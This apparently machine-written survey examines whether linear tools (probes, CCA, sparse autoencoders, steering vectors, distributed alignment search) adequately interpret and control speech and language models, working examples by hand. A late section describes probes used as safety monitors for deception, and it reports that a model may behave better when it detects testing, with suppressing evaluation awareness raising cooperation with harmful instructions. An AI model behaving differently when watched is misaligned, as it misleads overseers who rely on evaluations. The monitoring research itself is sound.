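# Whether linear models are adequate for interpreting and controlling deep models of speech and language

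## Hidden states, directions and subspaces

Deep models of language and speech are neural networks that turn text or audio into long lists of numbers and compute with those lists. People can't interpret these numbers by looking at them, so researchers have built tools to find out what information they encode and to change it. Most of these tools are linear, meaning that they take weighted sums of the numbers or add a fixed list of numbers, called a vector, to them. For instance, a linear classifier can predict from a network's internal numbers whether a verb is in the past tense, and adding a fixed vector to those numbers can make the output more positive in tone. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) observe in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* that much of the work on interpreting and controlling such networks relies on linear models, despite known exceptions.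 The networks themselves are not linear, which raises the question of how adequate linear tools are for them.

### From text or audio to hidden states

Nearly all the models discussed here are transformers. A transformer for text splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has one vector per token, called the token's hidden state (many papers say "activation"), and these vectors have the same dimension $d$ at every layer. A generative language model learns by predicting the next token. BERT, an older text model common in this literature, learns by filling in tokens hidden from it during training.

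Each layer makes two additions to the hidden state. Attention compares the hidden states at different positions, works out how much weight each position should give to the others, and adds the weighted mixture. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats each position separately, then adds a contribution of its own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the mechanisms of such models, writes this as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

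$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

A hidden state is a running total of the starting vector and whatever the layers below have added. Researchers call this total the residual stream. Because layers pass on their results by addition, there is good structural reason to hope that linear tools will work. But the layers compute those results nonlinearly. The MLP computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1h+b_1)+b_2$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function (in the original transformer, one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and attention weights are also nonlinear in the hidden states. A property of the text therefore need not be represented along a straight line.

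Speech transformers have the same stack behind a different front end. In wav2vec 2.0, convolutional layers turn the raw waveform into a sequence of vectors, one per short frame of audio, and the transformer turns each vector into a hidden state that depends on the surrounding speech. According to *ASR Error Detection via Audio-Transcript entailment* (2022), training masks spans of frames and sets a contrastive task, in which the network picks the true target for a masked frame from among false ones. HuBERT has a similar architecture but a different task. In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) first sorted the frames into clusters and then trained the network to predict the cluster of each masked frame. Both models are self-supervised because this stage of training needs no transcripts.

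OpenAI trained its speech recogniser, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, with no self-supervised stage (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Its encoder turns a spectrogram (a record of how much energy each frequency carries at each moment) into hidden states for frames, and its decoder writes the text. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) compares the smaller versions of the two designs, wav2vec2-base and the encoder of Whisper-small. Both have 12 transformer layers and 768 numbers per hidden state, so depth and width cannot explain a difference in what a linear classifier reads from them. Such a difference could come from the training objective, but it could also come from the amount of data, since wav2vec2-base was trained on 960 hours of audio, roughly a seven-hundredth of Whisper's total.

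Speech language models run speech tokens through a language model. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (2026) indexes their hidden states by token position and layer, as for text.

Text and speech pose different problems even when the stack is the same. *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models* (de Heer Kloots, Boersma and Zuidema, 2025) points out that spelling separates "sun" from "son", which sound alike, while intonation separates two readings of "Do you like coffee or tea?" that look alike on the page. Written text is also already divided into units, whereas audio has no marked boundaries between sounds, and the sounds vary in length. To study the hidden states of a speech model, researchers must therefore align the recording with a transcript before they can tell which phone (a speech sound such as [b]) a frame belongs to, while the identity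 of a text token is already known. Naowarat and colleagues used alignment software to give every HuBERT frame one of 39 phone labels, and any mistake in such an alignment carries over into the property under study.

### Directions, subspaces and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a researcher tries to find or change in a hidden state, such as the sentiment of a review or the vibration of the vocal folds (voicing) that distinguishes [b] from [p]. *Understanding AI from the Inside* defines a feature more strictly, as something that both predicts a concept and causally affects the model's behaviour. The looser definition is more useful for judging linear tools because it doesn't assume that the model uses what the researcher has found.

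A direction is a line through the space of hidden states. For example, a toy hidden state with only two numbers might be $h=(3,1)$, and a direction might be $u=(0.6,0.8)$, which has length one. The score of $h$ along $u$ is the weighted sum $0.6\times3+0.8\times1=2.6$. The projection of $h$ onto $u$ is the point 2.6 units along that line, $(1.56,\,2.08)$. Subtracting the projection from $h$ leaves $(1.44,\,-1.08)$, whose score along $u$ is zero. The same arithmetic applies to hidden states with 768 numbers.

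A linear subspace extends the idea of a direction to planes and higher-dimensional flat spaces through the origin. If the columns of a matrix $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, then $P=UU^\top$ projects onto it: $Ph$ is the part of the hidden state inside the subspace and $(I-P)h$ is the rest. Projecting again changes nothing, so $P^2=P$. A feature with two values can fit on one line, but one with many values usually needs more dimensions. Naowarat and colleagues, for example, looked for a subspace of several dimensions to represent a person's profession, which had 28 labels in their biographies. They also found that two estimation methods could return different subspaces from which the same feature could be read equally well, so a feature may not have a unique subspace.

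Researchers use the word "direction" both for a vector that scores hidden states and for a vector that is added to change them. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) show in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that these are mathematically different objects. Suppose someone multiplies the first number in every hidden state by ten and adjusts the rest of the network to compensate. The first number in a vector meant for adding must then be multiplied by ten too, while the first number in a scoring vector must be divided by ten to keep the score the same. Both vectors are lists of $d$ numbers, so they are easy to confuse, but the vector that scores a feature well need not be the one that changes it when added.

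How many features can a hidden state hold? Only $d$ directions can stand at right angles to one another in $d$ dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store far more features than that by letting the directions overlap a little. A hidden state is then approximately a sum

$$h \approx \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i \phi_i, \qquad m \gg d,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its strength for the input in question. Overlap has a price. Three directions spaced evenly around a plane are 120 degrees apart, and a feature of strength 1 on one of them registers as $-0.5$ on each of the others, which is a lot of interference. In high dimensions the price drops steeply: two directions drawn at random in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in size. If only a few features are present at once, the interference stays small.

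Superposition would explain why single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. *Understanding AI from the Inside* classes it as a hypothesis, since such neurons can also arise in a network that has no more features than neurons. Random directions are usually nearly perpendicular, so two nearly perpendicular feature directions are weak evidence that the model has arranged them that way.

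### What "linear" can mean

People who call a feature linear may mean different geometries. The simplest is that the feature lies on a single direction, so that moving along it gives more or less of the feature. The phonological arithmetic in *[b] = [d]* (2026) is an example. Subtracting the vector for [t] from the vector for [d] and adding the vector for [p] gives a result close to [b], as if voicing were one fixed step. A looser claim is that the feature occupies a subspace of several dimensions, with no single line that carries all of it. Alternatively, the hidden states may lie on a curved manifold, such as a circle or a helix.

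Some language models place the seven days of the week around a circle, and Yao and colleagues cite this as a case where computation runs through a two-dimensional structure and no single direction suffices. Tuesday and Sunday get the same score along the line that points at Monday. Tilting the line separates them but interleaves the two halves of the week, so that Sunday lands, for example, between Tuesday and Wednesday. The circle does lie in a plane, which is a linear subspace, so the claim that the feature has a linear subspace is still correct. But the plane alone does not show which of its points the model uses. The centre of the circle, for example, is in the plane but represents no day. *Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory* (2026) gives an example from speech.

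### The strong and weak hypotheses

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features as directions. Its strong form covers all the features a network uses, and its weak form covers some of them. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the hypothesis's popularity to a 2022 paper by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, and counts 2 new papers that used the phrase that year and 447 in 2025.

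If the strong form covers every feature, one clear counterexample would refute it, and the circular representation of the days of the week is a candidate. However, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) states the strong form as a claim about "all or the vast majority" of features, which a single counterexample would not refute. Testing that version would require a census of features, which nobody has.

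The weak form is worse off, for the opposite reason. If it is taken literally, one good example proves it and no number of failures counts against it. Lee and colleagues complain that its defenders can always reply that a failing feature was not among the "some". A slightly different way to put the problem is that the literal claim is safe from refutation but not useful.

In practice, researchers rely on something in between and expect that the next feature they study, in the next model, will probably be linear too.

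Past successes give limited support for that expectation. Features with the same name may differ. For example, one experiment on "gender" turns "king" into "queen", while another looks at which pronoun follows "I asked the nurse a question". Newer models have different hidden states from the ones they replace. Layers differ as well, and the main theoretical results concern the last layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle ones. Even so, Lee and colleagues list more than thirty papers that assume the hypothesis to justify a method, compared with eleven that offer supporting examples and six that offer counterexamples.

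### A version that can fail

Their remedy is to stop asking whether the hypothesis is true in general. A testable claim has to name a model $M$, a layer or other location $l$, a dataset or distribution of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, and one feature $f$, together with a way of measuring error $\ell_f$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The feature is then linearly represented if some matrix $W$ and offset $b$ satisfy

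$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell_f\left(W\,\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x)+b,\;y_f(x)\right)\right]\le\varepsilon,$$

where $\mathrm{emb}^{(l)}_M(x)$ is the hidden state and $y_f(x)$ the correct value of the feature. If the error is simply the share of wrong answers, the condition says that some linear classifier reaches an accuracy of at least $1-\varepsilon$. "HuBERT represents voicing linearly" thus becomes something like "at layer 11, on these recordings, a linear classifier can label frames as voiced or voiceless with at most 5% error", and that can be false.

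A claim that vector arithmetic solves analogies needs to name the dataset, because accuracy can vary widely between datasets. GloVe, an early set of word vectors, reportedly solved 75% of the analogies in one test this way but fewer than 30% in a larger one.

The tolerance $\varepsilon$ means little without a baseline score beside it. If 95% of the frames were voiced, a classifier that ignored the hidden state and always answered "voiced" would pass at a 5% tolerance. The choice of target can also decide the result. A linear classifier with seven outputs can easily tell apart seven points on a circle, so the days of the week pass if the target is the name of the day. A linear regression that predicts the day's number from 1 to 7 fails, because the number jumps from 7 back to 1 between neighbouring points on the circle. Lee and colleagues list the days among the non-linear cases, but under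 their own definition the classification depends on how one specifies the feature.

All of this concerns formation, which is whether the feature can be read from the hidden state. Use is whether later computation depends on the feature. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) warns that a successful classifier on a speech model may rely on a correlate that the model does not use. Lee and colleagues therefore require an intervention to show use. The researcher alters the hidden state in a specified way, and the output must change as it would have if the feature had been different. This half of the definition has no tolerance, so it does not specify how large or consistent the change must be. It also covers only features that have passed the linear test for formation, although a model could use a feature that no linear classifier can read.

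### Adequate for what

Whether a linear tool is adequate depends on its purpose. It adequately describes a representation if it recovers the feature within a stated error and does not hide structure that matters, such as the circular order of the days of the week. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers must be able to change the output in the predicted way by altering what the tool identifies. Control also requires that the change occur reliably on new inputs and leave the rest of the output intact. A vector that changes the accent of synthetic speech but garbles the words fails as a means of control, even if it reveals something about the model.

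*Understanding AI from the Inside* stresses that even a causally tested mechanism may not give reliable control over the behaviour it produces. Conversely, a method can control a behaviour while describing its mechanism incompletely. For example, a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may be only one of several structures involved in refusal.

Researchers who use linear tools disagree about why to trust them. Some think the tools are suitable because models mostly encode features linearly. Others prefer linear tools however models encode features, because a more powerful classifier might learn the task itself instead of revealing what is already available in the hidden state. Critics argue that linear tools miss or misdescribe part of what models compute, including curved representations and information carried by a vector's size rather than its direction.

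## How linear tools read, compare and change hidden states

Suppose each hidden state at some layer has only two numbers, and a researcher has recorded four states. Two come from inputs with a certain feature, such as past tense or voicing, and are $(2,1)$ and $(4,1)$. The other two come from inputs without it and are $(0,-1)$ and $(2,-1)$. These four points are enough to work through the main linear tools by hand. The second number is 1 with the feature and $-1$ without it. The first number is higher on average with the feature, but it also varies for some other reason, and the value 2 occurs in both groups.

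### Linear probes

A linear probe predicts a feature from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. For a feature that is either present or absent, the usual choice is logistic regression:

$$p(\text{feature}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

To fit a probe, the researcher freezes the model, runs it on labelled inputs and records the hidden states at one layer. An optimiser then adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ until the predicted probabilities match the labels as closely as possible. The researcher reports the probe's accuracy on inputs not used for fitting. Most studies repeat this at every layer.

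The probe's formula is nonlinear, but the probe predicts "present" whenever $w\cdot h+b$ is positive, so the boundary between its two predictions is flat (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). The linear assumption is that a flat boundary can separate the classes. For a quantity such as pitch, researchers instead use linear regression and assume that it rises at a constant rate along some direction.

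In the example, the weights $w=(1,1)$ give scores of 3 and 5 to the states with the feature and $-1$ and 1 to those without it, so a threshold of 2 separates them. The weights $(0,1)$, which give the first number no weight, also separate them perfectly. Linear regression on labels of $+1$ and $-1$ produces exactly $(0,1)$. Logistic regression tends towards the same direction because that direction gives the widest margin, with the nearest points 1 unit from the boundary, compared with about 0.71 for $(1,1)$ with a threshold of 2. Two probes with perfect accuracy can therefore point 45 degrees apart, which matters a lot for changing the feature but not for reading it.

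Linear probing goes back to Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). They found that the classes became steadily easier to separate with a linear classifier at deeper layers, and explained this as an indirect effect of the last layer, which has to separate them linearly. This explanation applies only to the classes a network learns to output, so it gives no reason to expect that a property outside the training task, such as a speaker's accent, also becomes easier to separate.

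In *Categorize Early, Integrate Late*, Roll, Bhalerao and colleagues (2026) fitted probes at every layer of 24 speech encoders, using linear regression for quantities such as pitch and duration and logistic regression for gender, accent and 39 phoneme categories. To compare networks of different depths, they divided the position of the best layer for each feature by the number of layers. The best layer for phoneme category was on average 21% of the way through conformers (transformers with a convolution added to each block) and 49% of the way through ordinary transformers.

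Roll and colleagues attribute this difference mainly to architecture. However, 12 of their 17 transformers are versions of Whisper. The four self-supervised transformers in their table peak at 17% on average, slightly earlier than the conformers, so Whisper's training may explain the gap as much as architecture does. The probes could be accurate in either case, since locating a feature doesn't explain why it is there. Roll and colleagues also say that they measure "linear accessibility", meaning what a simple readout can extract, not how much information a layer holds.

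### Differences of means

An even simpler tool needs no optimiser. The researcher averages the states with the feature, averages the states without it, and subtracts:

$$v=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-}=(3,1)-(1,-1)=(2,2).$$

This vector can serve as a probe if one scores states along it and sets the threshold at the score of the point halfway between the two means. That point is $(2,0)$, which has a score of 2 along $(1,1)$, the same threshold as above.

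The method assumes that the feature adds roughly the same vector to every hidden state and that everything else averages out. Whether everything else does average out depends on the data. If the researcher had recorded only $(4,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, the difference would have been $(4,2)$, because the groups would also have differed in the other property, which moves the first number by 2. Adding $(4,2)$ to $(2,-1)$ gives $(6,1)$, which is not among the states with the feature. Researchers therefore prefer to build contrasting pairs that differ as little as possible apart from the feature, such as the same sentence in the past and present tense.

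Why does regression choose $(0,1)$ when the difference of means is $(2,2)$? Linear regression in effect multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the states' covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the numbers vary together:

$$\Sigma^{-1}v=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The inverse gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot regardless of class. The first number varies within each class, so regression gives it no weight when the second is available. The difference of means includes the first number because the classes differ in it on average. Regression is therefore better for telling the classes apart, while the difference of means describes how one class is displaced from the other.

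### Canonical correlation analysis

Probes predict a label. Speech researchers often want to compare hidden states with something that is itself a vector, such as the energy in each frequency band of a frame, or with the hidden states of another layer or model. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) does this by looking for directions on each side along which the two sets of vectors correlate. Pasad (2025), in *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, sets out the method. It takes pairs of vectors $(x_i,y_i)$, for example the hidden state for a phone and a code for that phone's identity. After subtracting the means, it finds the pair of directions

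$$a_1,b_1=\underset{a,b}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{corr}(a^\top X,\;b^\top Y).$$

CCA then finds the next most correlated pair of directions whose projections are uncorrelated with the earlier ones on the same side, and repeats this until there are as many pairs as the smaller space has dimensions. The solution comes from an eigenvalue problem, so it needs no iterative training. The CCA score is the average of the correlations $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_d$ of the $d$ pairs, and lies between 0 and 1.

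When CCA compares the four example states with their labels of $+1$ and $-1$, there is only one pair of directions to find. CCA gives $(0,1)$ for the states, as regression does, and the score is 1, compared with a correlation of 0.89 along $(1,1)$. Multiplying the first number in every state by ten would leave the score at 1 but change the difference of means to $(20,2)$. Being unaffected by scale makes CCA convenient for comparing two models, because the scale of a number inside a network is often arbitrary.

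Other measures treat scale differently. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Pasad also describes, gives more weight to directions in which the states vary strongly. Its formula is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. On the same four states and labels it comes to about 0.76. Neither score is wrong. They differ over whether stretching a hidden state along one axis counts as changing it.

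CCA is unreliable when examples are few. With 768 numbers in each hidden state and only 700 examples, some direction will almost always correlate perfectly with any label, even a random one. Researchers add a small constant to the diagonals of the covariance matrices to stabilize the calculation, and they have also devised two variants. One of them, *SVCCA* (2017), discards the directions in which the vectors vary least, assuming these are mostly noise, and then runs CCA on the rest. The paper that introduced SVCCA used it to compare a layer at different points in training with the same layer at the end, in networks that classify images.

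Directions with low variance can still carry useful information, though. In the example, one direction accounts for 87% of the variance, but keeping only that one would lower the correlation with the label from 1 to 0.85. The usual setting keeps 99% of the variance, so it would keep both directions here. The other variant, projection-weighted CCA, keeps every direction but gives more weight to those that account for more of the original vectors. Pasad prefers it because it has no variance threshold to set, and uses it to compare the layers of speech models with spectral features, phone and word identity, parts of speech and word meaning.

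All the versions measure only linear relations. For example, if a property equalled the square of a number in the hidden state, and that number were distributed symmetrically around zero, the two would have zero correlation even though the number determined the property.

### Sparse autoencoders

All the tools so far need the researcher to decide in advance which feature to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of directions from unlabelled hidden states. It is a small network, separate from the model under study, with an encoder that turns a hidden state into a list of feature strengths $z$ and a decoder that rebuilds the state from them. A common version is

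$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(h-b_d)+b_e\big),\qquad \hat h=W_d\,z+b_d,$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i,$$

so the autoencoder has to rebuild the state accurately while keeping the total strength low. The list $z$ is usually much longer than the hidden state, but for any one input most of its entries are zero. After training, researchers look at the inputs that make each entry largest and give it a label. Lee and colleagues mention an early study that found an entry for words beginning with "w" in Pythia-70M, a small language model.

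The decoder is the part that relies on the linear assumption. It rebuilds each hidden state as a sum of fixed directions, as the superposition hypothesis proposes. The encoder is not linear, because the ReLU after its weights sets a feature to zero when its score is below a threshold, which a weighted sum alone cannot do. Lee and colleagues describe the encoder's single layer as linear, which is fair for the weights but not for the ReLU.

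One such solution for the example states starts from $b_d = (0,-1)$, with one entry that adds $(2,2)$ and another that adds $(2,0)$. Then $(2,1)$ needs the first entry, $(2,-1)$ needs the second, and $(4,1)$ needs both. The encoder can detect the first entry's feature from the second number alone, along $(0,1)$, while the decoder writes it along $(1,1)$. An autoencoder thus has separate vectors for reading and writing a feature.

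However, training would favour a different solution if the autoencoder had entries to spare. If every decoder direction has length one, as is usual, rebuilding $(4,1)$ from two entries takes a total strength of 4.83, while a third entry pointing at it needs only 4.47. The penalty would then be lower for an autoencoder that gave each state its own entry, and no single entry would stand for the feature. Researchers call this tendency in real autoencoders feature splitting. So a feature's absence from the list of entries is weak evidence that the model has no direction for it.

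### Projecting a direction out and adding a vector

Projecting out a direction means subtracting the hidden state's projection onto it. For a vector $v$ of any length, this gives

$$h'=h-\frac{v\cdot h}{v\cdot v}\,v.$$

In the example, with $v=(1,1)$, the formula sends both $(2,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ to $(0.5,-0.5)$, and both $(4,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ to $(1.5,-1.5)$. The two classes now coincide, so no classifier can tell them apart. The assumption is that the chosen direction or subspace holds everything that distinguishes the classes. Concept erasure methods differ mainly in how they choose this direction or subspace.

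Steering adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

The researcher chooses a layer, the token positions to change and the strength $\alpha$, and the layers above then compute with the altered state. With $\alpha=1$ and the difference of means as $v$, the state $(0,-1)$ becomes $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ becomes $(4,1)$, so each state without the feature, once shifted, exactly matches a state with it. The researcher assumes that one vector suits every input. Doubling the strength sends $(0,-1)$ to $(4,3)$, a state that occurs in neither class, and the formula does not predict how the rest of the network would respond to it.

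The probe's direction, $(0,1)$, is the wrong vector for both removing and adding the feature, even though the probe has perfect accuracy and the widest possible margin. Projecting it out leaves the states with the feature at $(2,0)$ and $(4,0)$ and those without it at $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, so the classes still differ in the first number. Adding $(0,2)$ moves $(2,-1)$ to $(2,1)$, as intended, but it also moves $(0,-1)$ to $(0,1)$, which belongs to neither class.

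The direction $(1,1)$ works for reading, removing and adding the feature because the two classes have the same shape and differ only by a shift of $(2,2)$. Adding $(2,2)$ therefore turns each state without the feature into a state with it, and removing the component along $(1,1)$ makes the two classes coincide. Reading also requires the shift to be large compared with the spread within each class. Here the shift raises the score by 4, while two states of the same class differ by only 2.

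Either property can fail without the other. Suppose the feature added only $(0.5,0.5)$, so that the states with it were $(0.5,-0.5)$ and $(2.5,-0.5)$. Adding and removing the feature would still work perfectly, but the scores along $(1,1)$ would be 0 and 2 with the feature and $-1$ and 1 without it, so no threshold would separate the states with the feature from those without it.

Or suppose the states with the feature were $(2,0)$ and $(4,2)$. Their mean is still $(3,1)$, so the difference of means is still $(2,2)$, and a threshold of 1.5 along $(1,1)$ separates the classes perfectly. But adding $(2,2)$ to the states without the feature no longer produces either of the states with it. Projecting out $(1,1)$ puts both states with the feature at $(1,-1)$, halfway between the other two. The class means then coincide, so a linear classifier cannot fully separate the classes, but a non-linear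 one still could.

Real hidden states are more like these broken versions than the tidy one, because the classes rarely have exactly the same shape. Even if steering moved one token's hidden state exactly onto a state with the feature, the other tokens in a transformer would keep their old states, and attention would mix the altered state with unaltered ones. The four-point example can show whether an operation succeeds geometrically, but the operation's effect on the output depends on the later layers.

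### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses those later layers to search for a direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) starts from a proposed algorithm with named intermediate steps and tests whether the network computes the same steps somewhere in its hidden states. The network processes a base input, but part of its hidden state is replaced with the same part from a source input. If that part holds the result of the step being tested, the network's output should change as the algorithm's would under the same swap.

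The part need not be a set of neurons. DAS first rotates the hidden state with a matrix $R$, swaps some of the rotated coordinates, and rotates back. In the notation of Lee and colleagues, with $h_b$ for the base, $h_s$ for the source and $\Pi$ for the projection that selects the coordinates to swap,

$$h'=R^\top\big[(I-\Pi)Rh_b+\Pi Rh_s\big].$$

The network stays frozen while gradient descent adjusts $R$ to make the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible. The share of outputs that match is the interchange intervention accuracy. The linear assumption is that each step of the algorithm has its own linear subspace, orthogonal to the others. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) adds that another subspace holds activity that doesn't affect the output. The network itself can be arbitrarily non-linear.

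Swapping along a single direction replaces the base's score along that direction with the source's and leaves the rest of the base unchanged. The best direction in the example depends on the layers above. Suppose they check whether the second number is positive. Swapping along $(0,1)$ gives the right output for all 16 combinations of base and source, while swapping along $(1,1)$ gives it for 14. For instance, a base of $(2,-1)$ and a source of $(2,1)$ produce $(3,0)$, which lies on the boundary. But if the layers above check whether the sum of the two numbers exceeds 2, swapping along $(1,1)$ gives the right output for all 16 combinations, while swapping along $(0,1)$ does so for only 12. The two networks would give identical outputs on the four original states, and a probe would return the same direction for both. DAS can distinguish them because it uses the output after each swap.

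Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network they had trained to compare two pairs of objects. The correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. In the first hidden layer, DAS reached 100% accuracy using eight dimensions per pair to represent whether its objects matched. The best alignment that a brute-force search found with groups of individual neurons reached 60%. DAS also found a perfect alignment in a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. It aligned the model with two yes-or-no steps, one for whether the sentences contained a negation and one for whether one word entailed another, as "dog" entails "mammal".

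When Geiger and colleagues searched inside BERT's subspace for word entailment, they could split it almost perfectly (up to 98% accuracy) into one part for each word's identity. BERT had apparently stored the two words rather than the relation between them. The equivalent split in the small network had near-chance accuracy, which supports the claim that this network did compute "same or different". Perfect accuracy on swaps can therefore support the wrong description of a step if no one tests a simpler one. The accuracies also come from the same examples DAS used to learn its rotation, so they don't show how well the alignments carry over to new ones.

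DAS can sometimes find patterns that training did not put there. Geiger and colleagues applied it to untrained networks that performed at chance on the task with pairs. In small networks it could not improve on chance, but accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. They take this as a check that DAS cannot build entirely new behaviour out of random structure. The rise in accuracy is also a reason to run the same search on an untrained network whenever the layer is large. They also note that the map from hidden states to steps could be non-linear as long as it is invertible and differentiable, but that would give the search much more freedom to find such patterns.

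In the original method, the researcher must choose the number of dimensions for each step by hand. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) replaces that choice with a mask of values between 0 and 1, which gradient descent learns along with the rotation. The paper applies this version to the language model Alpaca.

### How much work rests on the assumption

In Google Scholar results from December 2025, Lee and colleagues found 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" for 2023, 149 for 2024 and 447 for 2025. These counts leave out much of the work with linear tools because they include only papers that use the phrase. For example, in a well-known 2019 study, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning recovered distances in syntax trees with a linear probe. The survey excludes this study because they chose a linear probe to stop it from learning to parse, rather than because of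 any hypothesis about the model.

The thirty-odd papers that use the hypothesis to justify a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder or a steering vector treat it as what Lee and colleagues call a methodological assumption. If the hypothesis were false for the feature and layer studied, the measurements in those papers would still be valid, but the justification for the tool would be weaker. Without a comparison, nobody could say whether a non-linear tool would have found more.

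A linear probe partly tests its own assumption that a flat boundary separates the classes, because its accuracy on new inputs will be poor if no such boundary exists. DAS also partly tests its assumption if the researcher measures the swaps on new inputs. But a difference of means exists for any two groups of hidden states, and an autoencoder returns a list of directions for any data. Researchers using these tools therefore need a separate test of the assumption, such as measuring the vector's effect on the model's output.

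### Monitoring and evaluation by AI developers

Developers of large models now use some of these tools to check what their systems are doing. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes were first used to find out what a frozen model's layers contain and later became safety monitors, for instance for signs of deception. Probes need little extra computation because they reuse hidden states that the model computes anyway. The same paper lists newer designs that go beyond a plain linear layer. Some smooth the readings with a moving average, which is still a weighted sum if the readings are linear scores. Others use attention to weight the tokens, and because those weights depend on the hidden states, the probe as a whole is not linear. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, OpenAI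 also uses activation probes as the first layer of its monitoring, ahead of models that review an agent's reasoning and actions. Such probes need not be linear.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) compared methods for detecting false answers and found that a model's confidence in its own output worked at least as well as probes in every model above 410 million parameters. The advantage of probes was that they could flag an error before the model produced any text. Steering did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested, even though the errors could be detected from the hidden states.

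Anthropic monitored hidden states on a large scale for its April 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview. (A system card is a developer's report on a model's tests and risks, released with the model.) According to hugobowne's summary in *White-Box Interpretability*, the company measured how strongly the features of a sparse autoencoder activated on transcripts from training, and an automated pipeline flagged those with activations at the 99th percentile. One feature, which Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing", activated when the model proposed emptying some files instead of deleting them. A percentile threshold will always flag something, and the label is an interpretation of the inputs that activate the feature, so the flags are best used to choose which transcripts to read.

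Steering has also been used in evaluation, because a model that detects it is being tested might behave better than it would in ordinary use. For the February 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness and repeated several tests, including automated behaviour audits and tests of deception and biology knowledge. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company reports modest increases in some kinds of misaligned behaviour in the audits, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, and limited effects elsewhere.

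Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may be somewhat more willing to assist with misuse in real deployment than in the ordinary tests. Or wondering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, so suppressing the thought would remove a safeguard that also operates in real use. The result could also arise if the intervention changed something besides evaluation awareness, as the vector $(4,2)$ did in the example where the two groups differed in more than the feature. Repeating the audits with random vectors of the same length would help rule out general disruption, but not a second property that differed between the contrasting examples.

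## The view that language models encode features linearly

Many researchers who use probes and steering vectors trust them because they expect language models to encode most features as directions. This expectation predates the transformer. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues studied the word vectors of a recurrent language model and found that "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". If adding the same vector to masculine words gives their feminine counterparts, then gender has a direction in the space of word vectors, and simple arithmetic can read or change it.

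### Word analogies

Researchers turned this observation into a test. For a question such as "man is to woman as king is to what?", they compute

$$\mathrm{emb}(\text{woman})-\mathrm{emb}(\text{man})+\mathrm{emb}(\text{king})$$

and take as the answer the word whose vector has the highest cosine with the result. The GloVe scores that Lee and colleagues report, about 75% on one test and under 30% on a larger one, come from questions of this kind. The larger test is BATS, which Anna Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016.

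The low score is less damaging than it looks, because the test is harsh. The computed point has to lie closer to the right word than to any other word in the vocabulary, so 30% is still far above chance. A relation could have a clear average direction and fail often because individual pairs deviate from it. What BATS does rule out is the tidy version of the claim, in which one constant step carries every word to its counterpart. (Similar arithmetic works for some speech sounds.)

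### Why the last layer is linear by construction

Modern language models have a built-in source of linearity at the point where they produce words. The model stores an output vector $u_y$ for every token $y$ in its vocabulary, which papers usually call the token's unembedding. To predict the next token, it takes the inner product of each output vector with the last hidden state $h$ (after a final rescaling) and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

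$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(h\cdot u_y)}{\sum_{y'}\exp(h\cdot u_{y'})}.$$

The denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

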